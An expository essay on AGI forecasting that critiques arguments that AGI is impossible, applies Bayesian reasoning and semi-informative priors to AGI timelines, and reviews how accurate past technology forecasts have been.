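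Lucas's argument therefore requires people to be able to recognize the consistency of every consistent system, which would be an astonishing power. Mathematicians can restate the Riemann hypothesis as the claim that every whole number passes a certain calculable test. Adding a claim of this form to a weak system of arithmetic gives a consistent system exactly when the claim is true. Anyone with the power Lucas's argument requires could therefore have proved the Riemann hypothesis in 1961 by recognizing that this enlarged system was consistent. Mathematicians took another 65 years to prove it, with help from a machine.

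Even if Lucas were right, his argument would not show that AGI is impossible. He accepts that machines may one day reproduce any particular piece of mind-like behavior, and outdo people in nearly all respects, as long as there is always something a mind can do that the machine can't. No job requires that something. Koellner also stresses that the debate concerns the mathematical outputs of an idealized human mind, and *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) lists among the argument's assumptions that this ideal person never endorses a false statement of the relevant kind. Definitions of AGI, however, compare machines with actual professionals, who make mistakes.

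Penrose thinks that the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that uses the same processes, and he gives a similar answer to Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI. Penrose's argument would leave AGI physically possible but rule it out on ordinary computers, which would still matter a great deal for forecasts that extrapolate from them.

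The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not count against Lucas's and Penrose's arguments, because Lean is a formal system and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine from finding a proof that exists within one.

### Complex systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith, who are strict materialists, accept the premise that the mind is physical. They first argued in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and again in October 2026, that nobody can obtain the models that AGI would require. A computer can only run a mathematical model. A human being in a natural and social environment is a complex system, which never settles into equilibrium and has no fixed set of possible states. Mathematics can describe such systems only in part. They conclude that no computer will reproduce what the whole system does, including conversation and spontaneous adaptation to new situations.

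The formal core of the argument is that complex systems are not ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins half the time loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.949. If everybody starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, but the typical player has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for the difference, so the average is a very poor guide to what an individual player should expect.

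Machine learning depends on a similar assumption. The usual guarantees about a system's performance hold only if the situations it is later used in come from the same distribution as its training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behavior and its environment keep changing, and so does the distribution, which means no sample of the past is adequate.

The gamble gives poor support to this conclusion, because it is non-ergodic and yet two lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that one can't generalize from such a simple case to real complex systems, so their argument depends on their separate claim that nobody can find adequate models of those systems. There they infer that failure is guaranteed from the fact that success isn't. Most people who learned to drive in Texas can cope with the traffic in Rome, even though they have no mathematical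 guarantee of doing so.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, made the best reply to the book. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) argues that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that no currently known mathematics can fully model a complex system, but conclude that no mathematics ever could. To establish that, they would need something like Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Instead, they cite eminent physicists who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics impossible.

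Rapaport also denies that AGI needs a full model of the world. People drive, talk and make plans with very incomplete models of it. A self-driving car is good enough if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even if it has some accidents that no human would. The definitions require performance within the human range, which includes a lot of error.

Landgrebe and Smith's own account of intelligence makes this harder to answer. They describe intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. So at least one kind of physical system has that ability, and evolution produced it without using any mathematical model. They could answer that evolution produced an organism, not a computer. But then they would have to explain why a computer couldn't come close enough for practical purposes, and the lack of a perfect model doesn't explain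 that.

Their treatment of the evidence is more careful than their headline claim. They report that OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming test and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. They also report that some models had apparently been trained on the answers. They accept that such failures weaken the case for general intelligence but do not show that AGI is impossible. Still, they expect better tests to show that machines cannot cope with sequences of text absent from their training data.

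Six weeks later, Alpöge released the proof. Nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before, so Claude can't have memorized one. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and is not a complex system in their sense, so the proof is compatible with their theory. That seems fair, but they would then need to make their prediction about unfamiliar text much narrower. They would still be claiming that machines will fail at open-ended work with people, which we would have to judge by how well machines do that work.

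### The intractability of learning to be human

The third argument, from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, includes a theorem about machine learning. They grant that human cognition is a form of computation, and so that AGI is possible in principle, but argue that finding it by machine learning is intractable. This means roughly that the resources required grow explosively with the size of the problem. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

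They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her task is to find a program A, below a given size, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviors, B_s is the set of behaviors a human might display in s, and n measures how complex the situations are. If there are 100 possible replies to a remark and a person might give any of five, a random choice is right 5% of the time. Dr. Ingenia only has to beat 5% by a small margin ε(n), which must not shrink too quickly as n grows, and to succeed with a modest probability.

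The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem that is known to be hard. In that problem, one is given labeled examples and must decide whether some small, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance, with a promise that one of the two is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat chance would show that the labels were predictable, and repeated failure would show that they weren't. But computer scientists have shown that this problem is intractable under standard assumptions, which almost all of them believe but nobody has proved, so under those assumptions the fast learning method can't exist.

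Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests but fails in exponentially many situations. They extend this conclusion to particular abilities, such as language, reasoning and problem-solving.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues describe Dr. Ingenia's examples as coming from human behavior, but their proof lets the examples come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The theorem therefore shows only that no fast method can learn *every* such distribution, which was already well known. Cryptographers, for instance, deliberately design functions whose outputs nobody can learn to predict. Human behavior has a great deal of structure, so a method might learn it easily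 even if it fails on those functions.

Guerzhoy's most effective point is that one could replace human behavior in the proof with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which machines have done since 2012. They succeeded because their designers chose networks with a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to learn the kinds of pattern that photographs contain. The theorem doesn't rule out finding the right bias for AGI, though perhaps nobody ever will.

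To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behavior contains something that is hard to learn. One might argue that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including the cryptographic ones. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the data include the written intermediate steps, and that the task is no longer natural if the data leave them out. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behavior is learnable.

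A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), connects this with evolution. On the broader view that *no* physical process could tractably produce beings with human-level language, either the standard assumptions about hard problems are false or our own evolution was exponentially unlikely. The second option is the possibility of extreme luck again. It is consistent, but having to accept it is a serious weakness in an argument against AGI.

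The theorem's criterion for success also doesn't fit most definitions of AGI. Dr. Ingenia's program succeeds if it does what a human might do. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, so a program that proved it would arguably fail by this criterion, even though beating the professionals is a success by LEAP's standard.

The proof does count against van Rooij and colleagues once they extend their conclusion to problem-solving. They can reply that it is one success among exponentially many failures, and that a single case can't refute a theorem about what happens as situations become more and more complex. But that reply also weakens the case against AGI, because the occupations in LEAP's definition contain a finite number of tasks of limited complexity. A system could do all of them and still fail in exponentially many situations that never come up at work.

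### How much an argument can change a probability

All of these arguments look flawed, but the objections to them might be flawed too, and some readers will find one of the arguments convincing. How low should those readers' credence in AGI be?

A method for answering this comes from a paper on catastrophic risks, such as the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. When an expert report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe, that is really the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. The reader's own probability has to include the chance that it isn't:

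P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, then the probability of disaster is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

An impossibility proof is the special case in which P(X | A) is zero. Suppose that someone has 90% trust in such a proof, and would give AGI a 60% chance if the proof turned out to be flawed. Their credence in AGI should be 0 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. To get below one in a thousand, they would need more than 99.8% trust in the proof. The formula works in the same way for an argument that would make AGI certain:

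| Trust in the argument | AGI, if a sound argument makes it impossible | AGI, if a sound argument makes it certain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 80% |
| 90% | 6% | 96% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 99.6% |

(Both columns use 60% for the chance of AGI if the argument is flawed. That number has to come from other evidence. A bad argument against AGI is not a reason to believe in it.)

Even 90% is a lot of trust to put in any argument above. Ord and colleagues suggest asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model fits the case and whether the calculations are correct. For the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues, one might give the theory 98% and the calculations 99%. The model is the weak part, because it uses an arbitrary distribution to represent human behavior. Someone who gives the model 20% should have about 19% trust in the whole argument, and a credence in AGI of about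 48%. Checking the proof by computer in Lean could raise the 99% almost to 100%, but it wouldn't change the 20%.

Several impossibility arguments lower the credence in AGI more than one does only if they are independent. If three independent arguments each have a 30% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, and the credence in AGI falls to about 21%. But the arguments from Gödel, complexity and intractability all depend on the assumption that if no machine can reproduce a human mind, no machine can do the work. If that assumption is wrong, none of them rules out AGI as LEAP defines it. If the three were either all sound or all unsound, they would lower the credence only as far as one argument does, to 42%.

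Trust in an argument should also change with events. Suppose somebody at the start of 2026 had 50% trust in an argument that machines can't solve really hard problems. They thought AI had a 2% chance of helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis that year if the argument was sound, and 10% if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the proof should reduce their trust to 17%. If they keep 60% as the chance of AGI if the argument is unsound, their credence in AGI rises from 30% to 50%.

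The arguments for possibility need the same discount, and even if they are sound, they don't make AGI by 2035 certain. Suppose someone is 95% confident that the argument from the brain is sound, and would give AGI a 50% chance of being physically possible if it isn't. Their credence that AGI is physically possible should be 97.5%. If they would give AGI by 2035 a 28% chance if the argument is sound and a 14% chance if it is flawed, their credence in AGI by 2035 should be 27.3%. Complete certainty that the argument is sound would raise that only to 28%.

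## Choosing a starting probability when the science says little

The examples above used invented figures for the chance of AGI, such as 60% and 28%. Bayes' rule can't supply such figures, because it only turns one credence into another. Anyone who thinks the arguments about possibility leave the question open still needs a prior, and different ways of choosing one give very different answers.

### Equal chances for every possibility

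The oldest method is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when you have no reason to think one is more likely than another. It works well for dice, because the six faces are alike in every way that could affect the roll. For AGI, it seems to give the same answer for different dates. AGI will either arrive by 2100 or not, so the probability is 50%, and the same reasoning gives 50% for arrival by 2036. Both figures can be right only if there is no chance that AGI arrives between those dates.

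One could instead divide the future by decade. AGI might arrive in the rest of the 2020s, in any of the seven decades from the 2030s to the 2090s, or not by 2100. Eight of these nine possibilities include AGI, so if all nine are equally likely, its probability is 89%. One could also divide by method, so that AGI comes from language models, from a simulated brain, from something nobody has thought of yet, or not at all. Three of these four possibilities include AGI, so the same reasoning gives 75%.

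The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed with an imaginary factory that the problem is general. The factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we know nothing else about them. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that the next cube has sides of 1 cm or less is 1/2. But each face has an area of up to 4 cm², and a 1 cm cube has faces of 1 cm², so if all areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8. Length, area and volume describe the same cubes, and we have no reason to prefer one description over the others.

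The same problem arises when forecasting AGI. Suppose we knew that AGI would take at most another 100 years of research. If it is equally likely to arrive in any year, there is a 50% chance that it arrives in the first 50. But if the amount of research done each year doubles every 20 years, the first 50 years contain only about 15% of the century's research. Someone who treats every unit of research as equally likely to produce AGI will therefore put the chance at about 15%.

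### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied indifference more usefully. Suppose an event has the same chance, p, of happening on every trial, but we don't know p. Laplace treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then used the results of the trials to update those probabilities.

The resulting formula doesn't need calculus. Imagine that a computer picks p at random between 0 and 1. For each trial it picks another random number, and the trial succeeds if that number is below p. For n trials in a row to fail, p has to be the smallest of the n + 1 numbers picked. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability of n failures is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the probability of n + 1 failures is 1/(n + 2). After n failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is therefore

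[1/(n + 2)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

and the chance that it succeeds is 1/(n + 2). This is a case of the rule of succession, which in general gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. It is as if we had already seen one success and one failure before the trials began.

AI became a research field with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then is a trial, there were 65 failures by the end of 2020, and the rule gives a chance of 1/67, or 1.5%, for 2021. For the 16 years to the end of 2036, we multiply each year's chance of failure: 66/67 × 67/68 × … × 81/82. Nearly everything cancels, leaving a 66/82 chance of no AGI by then, so the chance of AGI is about 20%.

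The rule gives too high a probability in the first year, when n is zero and the result is 1/2. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a research group's guide to this kind of forecast, points out that under this rule the people at Dartmouth should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%. If they had counted months instead of years, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. Hardly any ambitious project succeeds that fast, and they could have known this in 1956.

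*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) gives a more everyday example. A new building has stood for a month, so somebody guesses that it will stand for about another month. The rule of succession implies this guess, which is silly because we already know that buildings usually last for decades. For AGI, the rule implies even odds of arrival by 2086, only because 65 years of research had failed to produce it by 2020.

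### A prior with some information in it

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but replaces the 1/2 with a lower number, f, for the chance of success in the first year. In terms of imaginary observations, we start with one "virtual success" and 1/f − 1 virtual failures. After n real failures,

P(AGI next year) = 1/(1/f + n)

With f = 1/2 this is Laplace's formula again. Multiplying the chances of failure as before gives the chance of AGI within the next m years:

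P(AGI in the next m years) = m/(1/f + n + m − 1)

When f is low, failures should change your estimate less. Suppose you arrive in an unfamiliar country and it doesn't rain for ten days. If you started with a 1/2 chance of rain each day, your estimate should fall to 1/12. If you started with 1/50, it should fall only to 1/60, because you already expected ten dry days.

The number of virtual successes controls how firmly one holds the initial estimate. Suppose f is 1/100 and 50 years of research fail. With one virtual success, the chance for the next year falls to 1/150. With ten it falls only to 1/105, and with a tenth of one it falls to 1/600. Davidson thought the last two reactions were unreasonable for a project we know so little about, and he preferred between a half and one virtual success.

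To choose f, he looked at how other ambitious goals had fared, though it is hard to know which ones are really comparable with AGI. He thought the most relevant were technologies that an established scientific field was openly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out the fields that failed, he cautiously assumed a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to f = 1/300. A more optimistic assumption, 50% within 50 years, gives about 1/50.

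Two other comparisons suggested upper limits on f. If scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies at once, a high f for each would mean an implausible number of revolutions per decade, which suggested an f below 1/100. Changes to work and society as large as those AGI would bring have been very rare, which suggested an f below 1/130. A notable mathematical conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, though Davidson doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

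With f = 1/300 and 65 years of failure, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 16/(300 + 65 + 15), or about 4%. Davidson's overall estimate was higher, at 8%, because he also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research done so far. He considered f = 1/300 appropriate for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, but AI research was growing at about 11%. Each year of it therefore contained about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a field growing at the average rate. The 65 years of failure then count as about 161 trials and the next 16 years as about 40, which makes the chance of AGI 40/(300 + 161 + 39), or 8%. Faster growth adds past failures as well as future trials, but the estimate still rises because the 300 in the denominator stays the same.

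His third count again added a trial for every 1% increase, this time in the largest amount of computing power anyone had used to develop an AI system. Because computing was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it, this count put many trials into the years before 2036. The result was about 15%, partly because he gave half the weight to versions in which serious attempts began only recently, when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable.

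Davidson gave each way of counting an initial weight of 30%, put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible, and adjusted the weights for the failure to develop AGI so far. This gave a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Skeptical inputs lowered the 2036 figure to 1%, and optimistic ones raised it to 18%. These estimates are now out of date, because they describe what one could reasonably have thought in early 2021 without looking at what AI systems could do.

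Choosing among years, researchers and computing power is rather like choosing among the length, area and volume of van Fraassen's cubes. Davidson averages over several measures, using weights based on his own judgment, rather than finding the one correct measure. Still, his three central estimates of 4%, 8% and 15% are much closer together than one would expect from the principle of indifference alone.

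### Whether decades of failure show that AGI is impossible

If f is above zero, the formula implies that AGI will arrive eventually, as long as people keep trying. We can add the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, meaning that no trial will ever succeed. Suppose someone gave this hypothesis a 20% chance in 1956. How much should 65 years of failure have raised that probability?

If AGI is impossible, the failures were certain. If it is possible, the chance of n failures in a row is (1/f − 1)/(1/f + n − 1). With f = 1/300 and n = 65, that is 299/364, or 82%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that AGI is impossible then rises from 20% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82), or about 23%. With f = 1/2, the chance of 65 failures is 1/66, and the probability that AGI is impossible rises to about 94%. The next table gives the results for other values of f.

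| First-year chance, f | AGI by 2036, if possible | AGI is impossible, after 65 failures | AGI by 2036, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20% | 94% | 1% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 67% | 6% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 29% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 23% | 3% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 21% | 1% |

The argument "they have been trying for decades and failing, so it can't be done" assumes that AGI would probably have arrived by now if it were possible. To raise the probability that AGI is impossible from 20% to 50%, one has to think there was a 75% chance that a possible AGI would have arrived by 2020. That is a strange view for a skeptic to hold, because arguing that AGI is extremely difficult weakens the argument from failure. If it is that difficult, 65 years of failure are almost as likely if AGI is possible as if it is impossible.

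The top and bottom rows give almost the same forecast for 2036. The top row describes someone who expected AGI to be easy and has concluded from the failures that it is impossible. Someone in the bottom row expected it to take about a thousand years, and so has learned almost nothing from the failures. The forecast is highest somewhere between these rows, so a person who starts out more optimistic about the first year can end up more pessimistic about 2036.

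People have wanted to automate their work for much longer than 65 years, so one could argue that earlier years should count as trials too. But they should count for less than modern years, because people did much less in them that could have led to AGI. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 was worth only about 140 to 220 modern years. With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then still about 3%. If every year since 5000 BC counted equally, it would be about 0.2% for almost any f.

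The failures count against people who were confident in 2021 that AGI was coming soon. In the yearly model, no value of f gives more than a 20% chance by 2036. Anyone who gave a higher probability needed another reason, such as a faster way of counting trials or evidence from the AI systems themselves.

### Objections to the model

The most common complaint is that research, unlike roulette, doesn't consist of repeated attempts with the same chance of success. Nobody was going to build AGI in 1957, but a scientist in 2020 could use everything that others had found out since 1956.

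Assuming that AGI requires several separate achievements makes early success very unlikely, but it changes the forecast less than one might expect. Davidson tried versions with this assumption while keeping the chance of success within the first 100 years the same, so some of the probability moved from the early decades to the later ones. For f = 1/300, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. These versions leave open the possibility that, after 65 years, only one achievement is still missing.

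The answer changes completely if we know that several are missing. Suppose that AGI needs certain independent breakthroughs, that people have been trying for each of them since 1956, and that each had a first-year chance of 1/2:

| Breakthroughs still missing in 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 61% |
| Two | 4% | 37% |
| Three | 0.8% | 22% |

This is a much better argument for a skeptic than past failure alone, and it matches how many critics of AI argue, by naming things that machines lack. But it depends heavily on the breakthroughs being independent. If AGI had needed a thousand of them and 997 had come easily, most people would become more hopeful about the last three, but the model's probabilities for those three would not rise. Even with three missing, AGI within a century remains a serious possibility.

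A second objection is that f is close to arbitrary. Moving f from 1/1000 to 1/100, the ends of the preferred range, raises the yearly forecast from 1.5% to 9%, and Davidson accepts that a reasonable person could differ from his estimates by a factor of three or more. A forecaster could also count the failures twice. Anyone who chooses f today knows that AGI did not arrive in the twentieth century. If that knowledge makes a low f seem natural, the formula lowers the chance again for the same reason.

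One can reduce the arbitrariness by spreading the weight over several values of f and letting the record adjust the weights. Someone who starts with equal weights on 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 should have about 7%, 36% and 56% on them after 65 failures, and a forecast of about 5% for 2036. The record has nearly eliminated the most optimistic value. But it can't do the same at the other end. Equal weights on 1/1000 and 1/10,000 barely move, since 65 failures are unsurprising on both. A person with a very low f therefore has to defend it by argument, and explain why a serious scientific field should have had less than a 10% chance of reaching its central goal in its first hundred years. (Some philosophers would say that if f is this uncertain, one should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one.)

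This reasoning needn't make us take absurd projects seriously, such as turning lead into gold, a worry Davidson also considers. The inputs for alchemy would be different. Alchemists started much earlier, few people are working on the problem now, and the initial weight on impossibility should be higher. Alchemists also had no working example of what they were attempting, whereas human brains already do what AGI is supposed to do.

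The third objection is that the model ignores what AI can do. It would give the same forecast whether the best system in 2020 could write essays or only play checkers. Davidson left this evidence out deliberately. He asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and heard only, once a year, how much research and computing had gone into AI and that there was still no AGI. The answer is a starting probability, to be updated with evidence about actual systems. This is a fine defense of the method, but it means that anyone who has seen a modern AI system shouldn't adopt the 8% without considering that evidence.

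### The prior after 2021

If AGI in Davidson's sense (AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money) has still not arrived, the first step is to count the additional years as failures. Davidson calculated in advance that if there was no AGI by 2025, the 8% probability of AGI by 2036 should fall to 4.6%, mostly because fewer years would be left. In the yearly model with f = 1/300, the chance of AGI in a single year falls only from 1/365 for 2021 to 1/371 for 2027.

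Spending on AI has also grown faster than his cautious assumption that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. But this doesn't necessarily raise the forecast, because in the model based on computing power, past increases count as failed trials and only future increases can still succeed.

The larger change has to come from what the systems can do. A credence of 4.6% means odds of about 21 to 1 against. Suppose someone with that credence thinks the progress from 2021 to 2026 was five times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Their credence should rise to 19%. A factor of 20 would raise it to 49%, and reaching 90% would take a factor of almost 190. Someone who starts at 1% and accepts the factor of 20 ends up at 17%, so the prior still matters, though less than it did.

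The same evidence bears on whether AGI is possible at all. Someone who thought there was a 23% chance that AGI is impossible, and who thinks the recent progress was three times as likely if AGI is possible as if it is not, should now lower that chance to about 9%.

Treating each impressive result as separate evidence can make the update too large. Suppose that the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, the scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the progress in programming would each justify multiplying the odds by five if it were the only news. Multiplying these factors gives 125, which would raise the probability from 4.6% to 86%. But if all three result from the same underlying improvement in language models, the other two were to be expected after the first. Together they might justify a factor not much above five, which gives a probability of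 about 20%. The same applies to failures, since ten silly mistakes may all have one cause.

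## How often technology predictions have come true

Davidson's prior started from how long research fields take to reach their goals. One can also start from how often technologies that people predicted in the past arrived, and whether they arrived when expected. Published success rates range from 14% to 89%, and much of the difference comes from how researchers scored the predictions.

### Three studies with different pass marks

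Few people have checked old technology forecasts, and even fewer have checked forecasts that looked decades ahead. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) evaluated forecasts from government documents and other sources. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had in 1967 called very likely by 2000. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including an adventure novel.

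| Study | Years ahead | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 | Arrival close to the predicted year, within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | The same | 14% |
| Albright | 33 | Arrival by 2000, in the average opinion of eight judges | About 45% overall; about 80% for computers and communication; 50% or less in every other field |
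| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 | A fully tested system, a product on sale or a system in use by 2020, with partial credit | 76% overall; 87% for information technologies; 65% for physical ones |

(The percentages for Fye and colleagues are the ones that Kott and Perconti cite.)

Success rates depend on what counts as a success, so these results don't show that the military forecasters were five times as good as the long-range forecasters in the first study. Suppose someone forecast in 2000 that a technology would arrive in 2010, and it arrived in 2015. The rule that Fye and colleagues used counts this forecast as a failure, because it allows an error of only three years either way. But anyone who wanted to know whether the technology was feasible would call the forecast a success, since some people had said it would never work. If the forecaster had predicted 2010 in 1990, the rule would have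 allowed six years, and the same five-year delay would have counted as a success.

How a study counts early arrivals matters just as much. A technology that arrives ten years early is a failure under the 30% rule but a success for Kott and Perconti, who only asked whether it existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it, so the two tests could give very different success rates. Suppose 100 forecasts were all made 20 years ahead. Seven of the technologies arrive up to six years early, seven arrive up to six years late, 25 arrive more than six years early, 25 arrive more than six years late, and 36 still haven't arrived. The success rate is 14% by the 30% rule, 32% if the technology has to exist by the predicted date, and 64% if it only has to exist eventually.

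Kott and Perconti's results also depend on the measure. The 76% is an average that includes partial credit. Counting every forecast that was at least half right as correct gives 81%. The figure rises to 89% if a forecast only has to point to an area where research has advanced and is still going on, a test that a forecast of fusion power would have passed in any decade since the 1950s.

The 76% success rate doesn't measure any forecaster's track record. Kott and Perconti left out forecasts that were too vague to judge and rewrote hedged statements ("possible, if research succeeds") as definite predictions. Their list also contains contradictions, since one writer expected electromagnetic guns on aerial gunships and another expected none on any ground or air platform. Without the hedges, we can't compare the success rate with how confident the writers were.

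In all three studies, forecasts about computing and information technology did better than forecasts about other things. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. Kott and Perconti find the reasons "far from obvious". If Albright is right, this result is a reason to trust AGI forecasts only to the extent that better and cheaper computing leads to AGI, which is disputed. Kahn and Wiener's best-rated forecasts included "pervasive business use of computers". Businesses already used computers in 1967, so this forecast only required that use to spread.

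### Why reviewers disagree about futurists

Kahn and Wiener got about 45% right, though they had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, rejects the charitable reading that they meant only that most of the innovations were fairly likely, because the book has a second list of "less likely" innovations, described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favor are a probability of 83%, so everything on the first list should have been above that. If Kahn and Wiener had staked $83 to win $17 on each of the 100 forecasts, they would have lost about $3,800.

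Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far it could rely on long-range forecasts. He looked for better studies and mostly gave up. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he explains that old forecasts are often too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast said that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but whether that came true depends on what counts as reliable. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. And we usually don't know how well a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people would have done on the same questions, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser also commissioned a follow-up to the Fye study from the same researchers, but found its results hard to learn from too.

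Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the same organization, was more cheerful. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he asked the research firm Arb to score predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these three because they were famous for their stories, whereas people who are famous for predictions have usually become so by getting a few right. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

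| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the ambiguous and near misses | Right, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky uses the first of the two percentages. He thinks Heinlein did badly and Asimov did impressively, because many of Asimov's predictions were far from obvious. He concludes that casual guesses about the distant future have a mediocre but not hopeless record, and that people who put in more work should do better.

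Dan Luu, a programmer and writer, found a much lower success rate in a different sample, Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Of those with enough clear predictions to score, Patrick Dixon did best with 10% correct, followed by Ray Kurzweil with 7% and Michio Kaku with 3%. Kurzweil claims 86% accuracy, but when Luu scored the predictions that one of Kurzweil's associates had cited to support that figure, he counted 4 out of 59 as right.

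Luu also objects that Karnofsky's method leaves out near misses, which Luu would count as misses. (The last column of the table is a little stricter than Luu would be, since it counts ambiguous predictions as wrong too.) Some of the statements that Arb scored as right hardly predict anything, such as one that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full. Karnofsky rates Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", relying partly on a project in which volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Karnofsky reports the share of all grades in each category, but volunteers could skip questions, so the shares depend on which predictions they graded. When Luu looked at the average grade for each prediction instead, only three came out as true.

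Luu is right about the vague statements, and Karnofsky's generosity is worth checking because he was defending his own view that AI could make this the most important century in history. But strict scoring also loses information. A forecaster who is consistently two years early gets zero, although a reader who knew about the habit could learn a lot from them. Scoring is also quite subjective. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer had a language model extract predictions from one of Asimov's articles and score them on Arb's three-point scale. Even after he adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, the model's scores matched Arb's on only seven of the ten predictions that both had found.

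The two reviewers also ask different questions. Luu asks whether you should rely on what a futurist tells you, and the answer is plainly no. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can say anything about the distant future that is both surprising and reasonably likely to be true. A success rate of 35% or 40% is enough to show that they can, and he thinks it also justifies taking forecasts of advanced AI seriously. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser agree that past forecasters were overconfident, and Luu lists unjustified certainty among the most common causes of error.

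Bryan Caplan, an economist in Luu's comparison group, has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who made wild claims. Luu points out that this method will never predict a big change until the change is already very likely. A skeptic who bets every January that AGI won't arrive that year will win every bet until the year it arrives, so a perfect record wouldn't show that the skeptic can tell when AGI is coming.

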